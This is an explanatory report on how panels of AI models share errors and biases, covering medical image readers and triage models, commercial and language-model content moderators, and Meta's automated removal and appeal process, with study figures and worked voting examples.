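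The vote weighted by self-knowledge had a larger advantage. It produced about as many false findings as an average model but missed 36% of the real ones, compared with 56% for the average model. Nearly 40% of the weight went to one model, Gemini 3 Flash, so part of the gain may come from relying on a better model.

Requiring a true majority, four of the six models, made the panel worse at detecting disease. The panel reported almost no invented findings but missed 73% of the real ones. The average model misses more than half of the real findings, so the majority tends to miss them too, as Condorcet's theorem predicts for judges who are usually wrong. In a screening programme, where a missed disease may go untreated, such a vote could do more harm than a single model.

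Agreement that a finding was present was more reliable than agreement that it was absent. When at least five models reported a finding, it was always there, but this happened for only 19% of the findings present.

The models tended to make some of the same mistakes. They often invented common findings, such as cloudy areas in the lung, and missed rare ones, including 75% of fractures. Their most serious errors were proportionally most common on normal X-rays. The test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO did not include the healthy patients these X-rays represent. Wang and Li suggest that the models' training data contained too many abnormal cases. The X-rays all came from one hospital, and a program extracted the reference labels from written reports, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere.

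### A majority that finds no collapsed lungs

A panel can also fail completely on one disease. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five image-reading models on 432 X-rays of patients with pneumothorax. Pneumothorax is air around the lung that makes it collapse, and it can kill within hours. Radiologists had outlined the trapped air on every image.

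Three of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and MedVLM-R1, detected none of the pneumothorax cases. Lingshu found 86% and MedGemma found 47%. A majority vote of all five would therefore have missed every case, including those Lingshu found. Lingshu also raised false alarms on 25% of the images without a pneumothorax, so it could not safely replace the panel without further checks.

The failing models' reports did not sound unsure. In a related set of X-rays, Qwen2.5-VL described what a pneumothorax would look like and then reported none. HuatuoGPT-Vision described the lungs as well expanded. A doctor who read both reports would see two detailed explanations that supported each other.

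The five models have different developers, but four of them are built on versions of Alibaba's Qwen. This may explain some of the shared failure, but it cannot explain all of it, because Lingshu has the same base as HuatuoGPT-Vision. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to almost every question in the main test, so its failure was not specific to collapsed lungs.

These models were small, and their overall accuracy on the main test ranged from 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 70%. But even a version of Qwen2.5-VL with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) found only 4% of the pneumothoraces on that test.

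A simple statistical classifier that read the failing models' internal activity could distinguish patients with a pneumothorax from those without one better than chance, even though the models' answers did no better than chance. The internal activity therefore contained some of the information needed for the diagnosis, and changing how a model turns that information into an answer might help where adding more voters would not.

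### Two models as a second opinion

Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025) make a more optimistic case in *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4 and Claude read 234 chest X-rays and accepted a result only when the two agreed. GPT-4 was right on 62.8% of the images and Claude on 76.9%. The models agreed on 170 images, and were right on 77.6% of those and wrong on the other 38.

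Claude was right on 132 of the 170 images where GPT-4 agreed with it (77.6%) and on 48 of the 64 where GPT-4 disagreed (75.0%). Knowing whether GPT-4 agreed would therefore have given a doctor almost no help in judging whether Claude was right. These results cast doubt on the researchers' conclusion that agreement between independently trained models is a strong sign that a result is trustworthy. Most of the images had the reference answer "no disease", and a program that gave this answer every time would have scored 83.8%, more than either model or their consensus.

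In a second experiment, the researchers added clinical notes to 50 of the images and reported that 91.3% of the joint answers were right. But they had written the notes from the reference labels, so each note stated which diseases were present and which were absent. Like the radiologist's explanations, the notes gave the models evidence that pointed to the answer.

The figures for this experiment also conflict. The paper reports that both models were right on 42 images, but that Claude was right on only 38 in total. The 91.3% figure is therefore not reliable evidence for consensus, even as an upper bound.

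### Why voting keeps a shared bias

Voting among models cannot remove a bias they all share, and it can widen the gap between patient groups. Suppose a disease affects 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B. In group A, each model misses 10% of the patients, independently of the other models. In group B, the disease often looks different from the descriptions the models learned, so they all miss the same 200 patients. Each model also independently misses 10% of the other 800.

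A model working alone therefore misses 100 patients in group A and 200 + 80 = 280 in group B. When three models vote, independent errors cause the panel to miss a patient only if at least two models err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. The panel misses 28 patients in group A and 200 + 22 = 222 in group B.

| Arrangement | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Difference |
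|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 100 | 280 | 180 |
| Vote of three | 28 | 222 | 194 |
| Vote of nine | 1 | 201 | 200 |

Both groups benefit from the vote, but group A benefits more. Patients in group B are 2.8 times as likely to go undiagnosed as those in group A with one model, and about eight times as likely with three. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement and might not notice that the gap had widened.

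Voting can also strengthen a bias when the models err independently. If each of three models recommends an unnecessary test for 60% of patients in one group and 40% in another, the majority recommends it for 64.8% of the first group and 35.2% of the second. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to almost 30 because majority voting makes the models' more common choice in each group even more common.

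A panel misses far fewer patients when only one member has the bias. If one of the three models overlooked those 200 patients in group B, and the other two made only the independent 10% errors, the vote would miss about 60 patients in the group instead of 222.

### Identical cases with different patients

Some differences in how patients are treated are medically justified. A doctor who examines a 30-year-old with abdominal pain should consider pregnancy if the patient is a woman, and some inherited diseases are more common in people with certain ancestries. But a patient's income does not affect whether a scan would reveal a blood clot. Homelessness can justify a longer hospital stay, because the patient has nowhere safe to recover, but it does not make a broken arm more urgent. Researchers who look for bias have to separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

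In the largest test, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds while keeping the medical details the same (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). Nine models then produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on how urgent the case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to assess their mental health.

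The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The excess of mental health assessments was six- to sevenfold for some LGBTQIA+ groups, according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The models recommended advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for patients with low incomes.

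The medical details stayed the same, so differences in symptoms cannot explain these results. Omar and colleagues also compared the recommendations with clinical standards, and UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend. This comparison matters because a patient's background can be medically relevant. Depression, for example, is more common among LGBTQIA+ people, but that does not justify a mental health assessment for someone who came in with a sprained ankle.

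Accounts differ on how similarly the models behaved. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the patterns as consistent across all nine, even after the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons. Mount Sinai, where the research took place, says more cautiously that models "occasionally" changed their decisions and that some tended to recommend more care than necessary. Both descriptions can be true if all the models shifted in the same direction but some only slightly, since 1.7 million answers are enough to reveal small effects.

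If all nine models are biased in the same direction, choosing three of them for a panel will not balance the bias. How much bias remains after a vote also depends on whether the models change their advice for the same patients. If one model recommends an unnecessary assessment for one gay man and a second model does so for another, the majority could reject both recommendations. A consistent average bias across models does not show whether they err on the same patients.

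Changing the prompt can reduce bias but not remove it. UCSF reports that doing so reduced bias in 67% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Some biases appear in only some models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that the type and strength of bias varied with the model and the task. When the models wrote teaching cases, Baichuan left out ethnic minorities more often than Qwen and Ernie did. Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication. A panel of different models could outvote biases like these if the other members did not share them.

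### Newer models and the treatment of pain

The most recent evidence is more reassuring, at least on pain. American doctors have long given less pain treatment to Black and Hispanic patients than to white patients, and models could learn this pattern from medical text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. The models rated pain and chose treatments in 56 written cases, while the researchers varied the patient's race and sex.

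In the main test of all 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Models may show less bias when a case states the patient's race, so the researchers also ran versions that signalled race and sex only through the patient's name. They used two names for each group to avoid mistaking a reaction to one unusual name for bias. These versions showed no difference either. When the researchers analysed models separately, the few differences that remained favoured Black patients.

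The study also addressed a weakness of many earlier audits. If an audit changes a patient's race and 10% of the answers change, some or all of those changes may be random, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. Young and Matthews therefore used the same random settings for both patients in each pair and measured how often the answers changed when the patient stayed the same.

Young and Matthews cite a study in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions across six models. They also cite a study in which models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions even though the case stayed the same. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable, but much of the 20.3% could be random variation.

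The result does not show that bias in pain treatment has disappeared. The first part of the study, which tested four models, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The researchers wrote six of the cases with the help of a language model, and no clinician reviewed them. Clinicians wrote the other 50 cases, which gave much more precise results for pain ratings.

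Young and Matthews' findings also don't contradict the *Nature Medicine* study. They tested only race and sex, while that study covered many other decisions and found some of its clearest effects for homeless, LGBTQIA+ and high-income patients. Young and Matthews cite another audit, which compared models' emergency triage decisions with what later happened to the patients. It found that models made harmful changes to a patient's priority because of homelessness, psychiatric history or drug use, but not because of race, language or insurance. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not as careful about other kinds of stigma.

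The choice of model affected the opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patient, some models chose the high dose in 6% of their responses and others in 93%. A panel's opioid recommendation could therefore depend mainly on which models the hospital selected, even if the panel treated all groups equally.

### False beliefs about race

Models can also repeat false medical claims about a group even when they have no patient to assess. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each. Four physicians wrote the questions, drawing on discredited formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study found among medical students. Two physicians judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements.

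All four models gave some answers based on debunked ideas about race. Every model described nonexistent differences when asked how skin thickness differs between Black and white people, so a panel of the four would have unanimously supported the false claim that it does. All four also gave race-based answers about lung capacity when the question mentioned a Black patient, but not when it left race out.

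The models differed on some other questions. GPT-4 correctly said in every run that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference. All four models rejected the idea that white people have larger brains. A vote among the models could have helped with the question on pain, but not with the one on skin.

The physicians' method separates false claims from legitimate differences by checking them against current medical evidence. The date of that evidence matters for claims about kidney function, for example. Doctors once measured it with a formula that adjusted the result for Black patients, which could make their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delay treatment. Medical organisations have since dropped the adjustment, but older textbooks and web pages still contain it. Both OpenAI models recommended the adjustment in some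 runs, even when the question did not mention race. Separately built models could easily learn this kind of error from the same outdated text.

These models are now more than three years old, and later ones have improved in at least one respect. An earlier Claude model made false claims about pain thresholds, whereas Young and Matthews detected no racial difference in how newer models, including a Claude model, rated or treated pain. This evidence is indirect, because rating a patient's pain is a different task from answering a question about biology. It also doesn't cover kidney and lung formulas, so current models may still give race-based answers.

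Other stereotypes persisted after the 2023 test. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* compared the racial makeup of the cancer patients that chatbots described with that of real patients, which accounts for diseases that are more common in some groups. The chatbots did not consistently overrepresent Black and Hispanic people among cancer patients, but ChatGPT and Gemini were more likely to associate them with substance abuse.

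### Missed disease in images

In medical imaging, the main concern is underdiagnosis, or telling ill patients that they are healthy. A 2021 study found that chest X-ray systems underdiagnosed patients in under-served groups. The shared failures of skin-condition models, described earlier, also differed by race.

Error rates can differ between groups even when the model is not biased. For example, if older patients more often have small, faint tumours, a system will miss more tumours in older patients even if it processes every image the same way. Kale and Bajwa removed this effect by giving each group the same mix of cases. Their main test had 6,048 questions covering two sexes, three age bands and seven findings. For each combination of sex, age band and finding, 72 images showed the finding and 72 did not.

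After correction for multiple comparisons, the test showed no difference in accuracy by sex or age. It would probably have detected gaps of about five percentage points or more, but it did not cover race. Equal results are also less reassuring when a system performs badly for everyone. Two of the models missed every case of pneumothorax in this test, in both men and women.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that write reports on chest X-rays. Several general and medical models, including MedGemma, had small gaps between demographic groups but wrote substantially worse reports overall than the best systems. A hospital that chose panel members only for their small gaps could end up with models that make the same mistakes in every group.

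Matching the cases shows whether a model treats similar patients alike, but not how many people in each group a hospital would misdiagnose. If pneumothorax is more common among young men, a panel that never detects it will harm more young men, even though an audit with matched cases would show no bias. A hospital needs to measure errors both on matched cases and on the patients it actually sees.

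*Hearsay* (2026) reports that image-reading models often give a diagnosis when they have not received the image, instead of declining to answer, and that these diagnoses vary with the patient's demographic details. The differences run in similar directions to those found in systems that did receive an image. In a hospital, a model could be missing the image because a scan failed to load or because another agent passed on only a description of the patient. If the same fault affected the whole panel, its members could agree on a diagnosis based on the patient's age, sex or race, without any of them seeing the scan.

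## Bias shared by AI content moderators, and where they disagree

Moderation models can also react to the name of a group, or to the way its members write, rather than to a post's content. If several models have learned the same reaction, they will agree on removing harmless posts. But researchers often find that different moderation systems disagree about the same text, so a second system may either catch the first one's errors or repeat them.

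### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

Many moderation models learn from posts that people have labelled as hateful or harmless, often without knowing who wrote them. Training fits the model's hatefulness scores to these labels, so if most posts containing a certain word are labelled "hateful", the word alone will tend to raise the score of new posts that contain it.

Names of minority groups easily acquire this effect, because people who attack a group often name it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that 85% of the sentences containing a neutral name for such a group in HateXplain, a public set of labelled posts, were labelled "hate speech".

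If 85% of the training posts containing "gay" were hateful, a model with no other information about a sentence containing the word should give it odds of 85 to 15 of being hateful. Suppose a user writes that her gay neighbours are coming to dinner, and the rest of the sentence is five times as common in harmless posts as in hateful ones. The odds fall to 17 to 15, a probability of 53%. If only 30% of the training posts containing "tall" were hateful, the same sentence about tall neighbours would get odds of 6 to 70, or 8%. Real models learn from combinations of words instead of multiplying odds, so they can partly correct the effect if their training data includes enough harmless posts containing "gay".

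A threshold then turns the score into a decision. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) inferred from the services' answers that OpenAI's moderation service flags text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flags text above about 0.63. The post about the gay neighbours would be flagged at the lower threshold but not at the higher one, although the word "gay" adds the same 45 points in both cases.

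General language models that apply a written policy may need no labelled posts, but they bring biases from their training data and later tuning, according to research cited in *xList-Hate* (2026).

### A reclaimed slur and a coded insult

HateCheck's short test posts include "We fought hard for queer rights" and an insult that uses the same word. A model trained on posts where "queer" appears mainly in insults will give both a high hate score, and a second model trained on similar posts will probably make the same mistake.

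Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that four moderation systems in 2021 correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data containing plenty of friendly swearing and very few slurs used in solidarity.

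In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general language models, four specialised moderation models and Google's older Perspective service on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with the community members' judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

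Some of that gap may come from missing information. The community members assumed the author belonged to the group when they answered, while the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The models also included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

AI moderators can also make the opposite error and miss a coded insult. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a post, labelled sexist by human annotators, whose author has just seen a woman park "masterfully" for the first time. The post contains no slur or threat, and its most striking word is praise. To recognise the insult, a model has to connect the post to the stereotype that women park badly. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma passed the post and OpenAI's moderation service flagged it, so a majority vote of the three would have left it up.

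Lowering the threshold might catch the parking joke, but it would also remove more posts about queer rights. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure wrongful removals and missed abuse together, since a system that classifies posts by their vocabulary makes both errors.

### Five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues ran the broadest public test of commercial moderation services. In 2024 they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, but Google is now retiring it.

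The researchers used four public datasets. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts with mostly open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains implied insults and stereotypes written by people. ToxiGen also contains implied insults and stereotypes, but many are machine-generated. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmless texts that the service wrongly flagged, then the percentage of hateful texts that it missed.

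| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8 / 8 | 44 / 20 | 13 / 25 | 7 / 52 |
| Google Natural Language | 58 / 2 | 77 / 4 | 50 / 22 | 39 / 36 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20 / 28 | 61 / 10 | 32 / 42 | 16 / 64 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17 / 26 | 41 / 9 | 9 / 53 | 6 / 33 |
| Perspective | 3 / 21 | 42 / 21 | 22 / 55 | 1 / 75 |

One figure is doubtful. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen, 70.3%, implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33%.

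All five services wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most missed far more implied insults than open abuse. Some of these misses come from the threshold for flagging a post. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but it scored a hateful text higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

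Errors varied across the eight groups in the study. The services wrongly flagged many harmless posts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed coded insults against LGBTQIA+ people, and on ToxiGen, Microsoft's service separated hateful from harmless texts about them no better than guessing. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half were harmless, and it was similarly poor at distinguishing hateful from harmless sentences about disability. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was particularly weak at detecting hate against Asian and Latino people. The services were most accurate on posts about women.

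Some groups' posts might be harder to judge than others', so the researchers also swapped group names in otherwise identical sentences. Names for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in every service and both sets of sentences. The word "gay" had an especially strong effect, adding 0.24 on average. Amazon's scores changed most with names for Muslims and Jews, while names for Latino people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

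Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts and 1,086 missed ones, using a display that showed how much each word had contributed to the score. Slurs, reclaimed words, replies that opposed hate and plain statements that mentioned a group had all triggered wrongful flags. In the missed texts, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" had lowered the score.

These results show that the services have similar weaknesses, but they don't show how often all five fail on the same post. Wang and Song counted joint errors in their HateCheck test, but they tested different models.

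### Dialect, language and harmless remarks

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five labelled sets of Twitter posts. All five classified tweets in African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary, as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in standard American English. A panel of these classifiers would have shared this bias even though each was trained on different labels.

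In another 2019 study, which Sabadin and colleagues summarise, models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the likely dialect, which suggests that part of the bias came from the labels.

Dialect also affects newer models' judgments, but less predictably. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 3,000 sentences in five varieties of English and asked four models whether each version was hateful. The rewriting changed 20% to 23% of GPT-3.5's verdicts and 8% to 11% of GPT-4 Turbo's. Verdicts were more likely to change from harmless to hateful when sentences were rewritten in African American or Jamaican English than in the other varieties. However, many verdicts changed from hateful to harmless, and British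 English changed more of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts (10.5%) than African American English did (8.5%). The rewritten sentences also rely on stock phrases such as "Blimey, mate", so they may be a poor guide to how people really write.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models preferred to continue a text in standard American English even when it had begun in African American English. The preference was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Models with this preference might also misjudge posts written in African American English, but the experiment did not test moderation.

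The gaps between languages are clearer. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual moderation models, on contrasting hateful and harmless sentences in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system distinguished the two less well than a typical native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Adding a more capable model to a panel would therefore help speakers of most of these languages but do little for the other two groups.

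An audit that counts only wrongful removals could miss this problem. A system that can barely process a language may flag almost nothing written in it, so its false positive rate is very low while abuse gets through. Sabadin and colleagues found that the language a system handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated on this measure.

Offensive words and group names don't explain every false positive. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the harmless comments GPT-4o called toxic contained no offensive term. Comments with such terms had a higher error rate but were far less common. Larger models generally made fewer of these mistakes.

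The same researchers asked three models to imagine who might have written a wrongly flagged comment and in what situation. All three tended to imagine arguments, conspiracy theories and politics, even for comments that mentioned none of these. GPT-3.5, for instance, labeled "Yes you are." toxic. The imagined situation may not be the real reason a model flagged a comment, but adding topic cues to comments did change how often the models flagged them. Two moderators could therefore wrongly flag the same comment because both assume it was part of an argument.

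### How much the systems disagree

Fasching and Lelkes provide the strongest evidence that moderation systems do not all rate content alike. They built about 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with insults, calls for harm, and neutral or friendly phrases. Seven systems scored the sentences: Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

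Average scores on the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hate against "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. The systems' average scores varied widely for 98 of the 125 groups.

The systems disagreed even more about friendly sentences containing a slur, such as one that calls all members of a group great people but uses a slur to name the group. For slurs against Black people, Claude scored these sentences 0.86 to 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them 0.02 to 0.14. Mistral's service also gave nearly the maximum score to praise for white nationalists, which OpenAI's service scored at 0.02. Most of the systems almost never flagged praise for a group when the sentence contained no slur, which is better than *Lost in Moderation*'s results for Google's service would suggest.

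Differences in scores overstate differences in decisions, because each system has its own threshold. OpenAI's service flags text that scores 0.5, while Mistral's does not. The systems agreed more closely on hate based on race, gender and sexual orientation than on hate based on education or interests, and they agreed most on the worst slurs. The study used template sentences, which lack the sarcasm and context that make real posts hard to judge, so it can't show how often two services would reach different decisions on a platform.

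Even copies of one model can disagree. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained a small moderation model 40 times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that performed about as well as the published version. At least two of these copies gave opposite verdicts on 34% of the test texts. Among 16 copies of a second model, at least two disagreed on 24%. The 35 copies of the first model disagreed on about 35% of texts about LGBTQ people and about 30% of sexist texts.

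The often-quoted figure of about 30% is the share of texts on which at least one of 35 copies disagreed with the others. Any two copies disagreed on only 8.3% of the texts on average. Gomez and colleagues chose datasets that other researchers had designed to be difficult, so ordinary posts would probably produce fewer conflicts.

Their figures also imply that the copies shared most of their errors. When two equally accurate moderators choose between "toxic" and "harmless", they disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. The share of texts that both get wrong is therefore the error rate minus half the disagreement rate. On DynaHate, one of the difficult datasets, the published model was wrong on 41.9% of texts and pairs of copies disagreed on 8.4%. If the copies were about as accurate as the published model, two copies were both wrong on 41.9 − 4.2 = 37.7% of texts and shared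 about nine-tenths of their errors. The seed may determine whether a particular user loses a post, but a vote among retrained copies would correct few of the errors.

### Political personas

Developers can also create disagreement on purpose by giving a model political roles. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire while playing each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they selected 400 of the most extreme personas and had the model moderate posts or memes in those roles.

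Giving models a persona barely changed their overall accuracy, but it did change how strict they were. One Qwen model's accuracy on hate speech went from 80.8% without a persona to 81.3% with one. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 36.7% of posts when given left-wing libertarian personas and 31.5% when given right-wing authoritarian ones.

Personas mattered more when the target was political. Civelli and colleagues used 688 posts that human annotators had all labelled as abuse of a political group. The large Llama model detected 70% of the abuse against liberals when given a left-wing persona and 51% when given a right-wing one. For abuse against right-wingers, the figures were 63% and 76%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was stricter when given a left-wing persona, whichever side the abuse targeted.

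A panel of only left-wing or only right-wing personas would therefore tend to agree on judgments that protect its own side. Mixing the personas would expose some of these disputes, but it would add little on other hate speech, where even personas from opposite political extremes usually gave the same answer. Platforms may not use such extreme personas, and the experiment does not show which way an ordinary moderation model leans.

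### Different strictness, same direction

AI content moderators can disagree about many posts, and so look like a varied panel, while being biased against the same people. Suppose that three moderators each wrongly flag harmless posts in a dialect twice as often as harmless posts in standard English. The strict one flags 10% of the standard posts and 20% of the dialect posts, the moderate one 5% and 10%, and the lenient one 1% and 2%. If each stricter moderator flags everything that a more lenient one flags, the three disagree on 9% of the standard posts and 18% of the dialect posts.

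A majority vote flags exactly the posts that the moderate system flags, including 5% of other users' harmless posts and 10% of dialect speakers'. If the platform removes only posts that all three systems flag, these rates fall to 1% and 2%. Both rules remove fewer harmless posts than the strict moderator does, but they still remove dialect speakers' harmless posts at twice the rate of other users'.

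The commercial services show a similar pattern. Their rates of wrongful flags on Civil Comments ranged from 3% to 58%, but all five gave higher scores to sentences that named LGBTQIA+ people. Combining the services could change how many posts a platform removes but leave that bias in place. Their scores for Muslim, Jewish and Latino names differed more, so a combination might offset some of those biases. A platform can check whether it does by comparing the direction of each service's errors for each group, which an overall rate of disagreement does not show.

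### When the label itself is in dispute

All these error rates depend on labels, and some labels are hard to defend. Machlovi and colleagues' table of examples includes a sentence from HateXplain saying that a man received a traditional Muslim burial at sea. On its own, the sentence insults nobody, but it is labeled "unsafe". ShieldGemma and OpenAI's service also classified it as unsafe, so the benchmark scores both as correct.

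Hartmann and colleagues found more such cases when they reread the services' supposed errors. Depending on the service, they thought that 2% to 13% of the "wrongly flagged" texts were hateful after all, and that 7% to 12% of the "missed" ones were not hateful. They were unsure about many others.

Asking more annotators does not always settle whether a post is toxic, because the answer can depend on who they are. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A platform can judge its moderators against its written rules, the views of most of its users or the views of the people a slur targets, and the same decision may be right by one standard and wrong by another.

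Some disagreements between systems reflect a question about values on which reasonable people differ. Claude's high scores for friendly sentences containing a slur fit the view that the word does harm whatever the speaker means, while the low scores from OpenAI's service fit the view that meaning and context decide. If a platform replaced one of these systems with one that scores like the other, the disagreement would disappear from its records, but its users would be just as divided.

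A unanimous vote can also make a narrow preference look like a settled fact. If 55 of 100 users would remove a post and 45 would keep it, nine moderation models that have learned the majority view will all vote to remove it. Gomez and colleagues found that their retrained copies disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, so a split vote can point to a real dispute and give the platform a reason to ask a person to review the post. But the copies also disagreed on some texts that every annotator had judged the same way, so a split vote may also result from chance in training.

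## Automated removals and automated appeals

After a moderation model flags a post, the platform still has to decide whether to act on the flag, what penalty to impose and how to handle any appeal. Each step is a chance to catch a mistake, but if the systems used in the later steps misjudge the same posts as the first model, a user can go through several reviews and get the same wrong answer each time.

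Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case. It automated much more of this process in 2026, and users, journalists and some of its employees have described what went wrong.

### Detection and the second check

Meta uses a combination of language models and older algorithms to find posts that may break its rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Meta also keeps banks of banned images and removes new uploads that match them.

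thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*, a copy of a 2022 article from The Verge, describes a cartoon that Meta had wrongly banned. Software removed copies of it, 215 people appealed, and 98% of the appeals succeeded. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, took up the case. The appeals did not repeat the original mistake, but nobody used their results to correct the bank.

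In January 2025, Meta announced that it had started using language models to give a "second opinion" on some content before it took action, while it was trying to reduce false positives. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, at a time when the company was removing millions of items a day. Meta also reported that it had since cut its mistakes in the United States by about half. The second opinions may have helped, but Meta had also begun to wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, so the improvement can't be credited to the second opinions alone.

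In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years more advanced AI systems will take over enforcement wherever they consistently do better than its current methods, and that it will rely less on outside contractors. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. The goal was at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reports that Meta itself put the current share at 50%.

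The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). This should help them reverse the kinds of mistakes that reviewers used to reverse, but it could also teach them to uphold the kinds of wrongful removals that reviewers missed.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for both moderation and user support but recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In its public description of the process, Meta does not say whether it uses the same model at several steps. Doing so would make repeated mistakes more likely.

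### How strikes multiply one mistake

Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, explains Meta's penalties in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Meta immediately and permanently bans users for violations it considers "egregious". For other violations, users get a "regular" or "severe" strike, and penalties get heavier as strikes add up. The Board found the line between "severe" and "egregious" unclear and often contradictory.

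Instagram also has no temporary suspensions for breaking its content rules. The only temporary penalty is losing the ability to broadcast live, and there is nothing between that and a permanent ban, so a user can lose their account over a mistaken label.

A strike system treats each violation as further evidence against the user, which makes sense only if the model's mistakes are independent. Suppose a platform bans anyone with five strikes, and its model wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. A user who writes 50 harmless posts has about a 0.3% chance of a ban if the mistakes are random. But if another user writes in a dialect that the model often misreads, and it wrongly flags 20% of her posts, her chance of a ban after 50 harmless posts is about 98%. The platform would record her as a persistent offender because its model kept making the same mistake.

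A second check would save this user only if it read the dialect better than the first model did.

### Appeals against account bans

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision when a user appeals the loss of an account. Several users say they could not find a person in the process.

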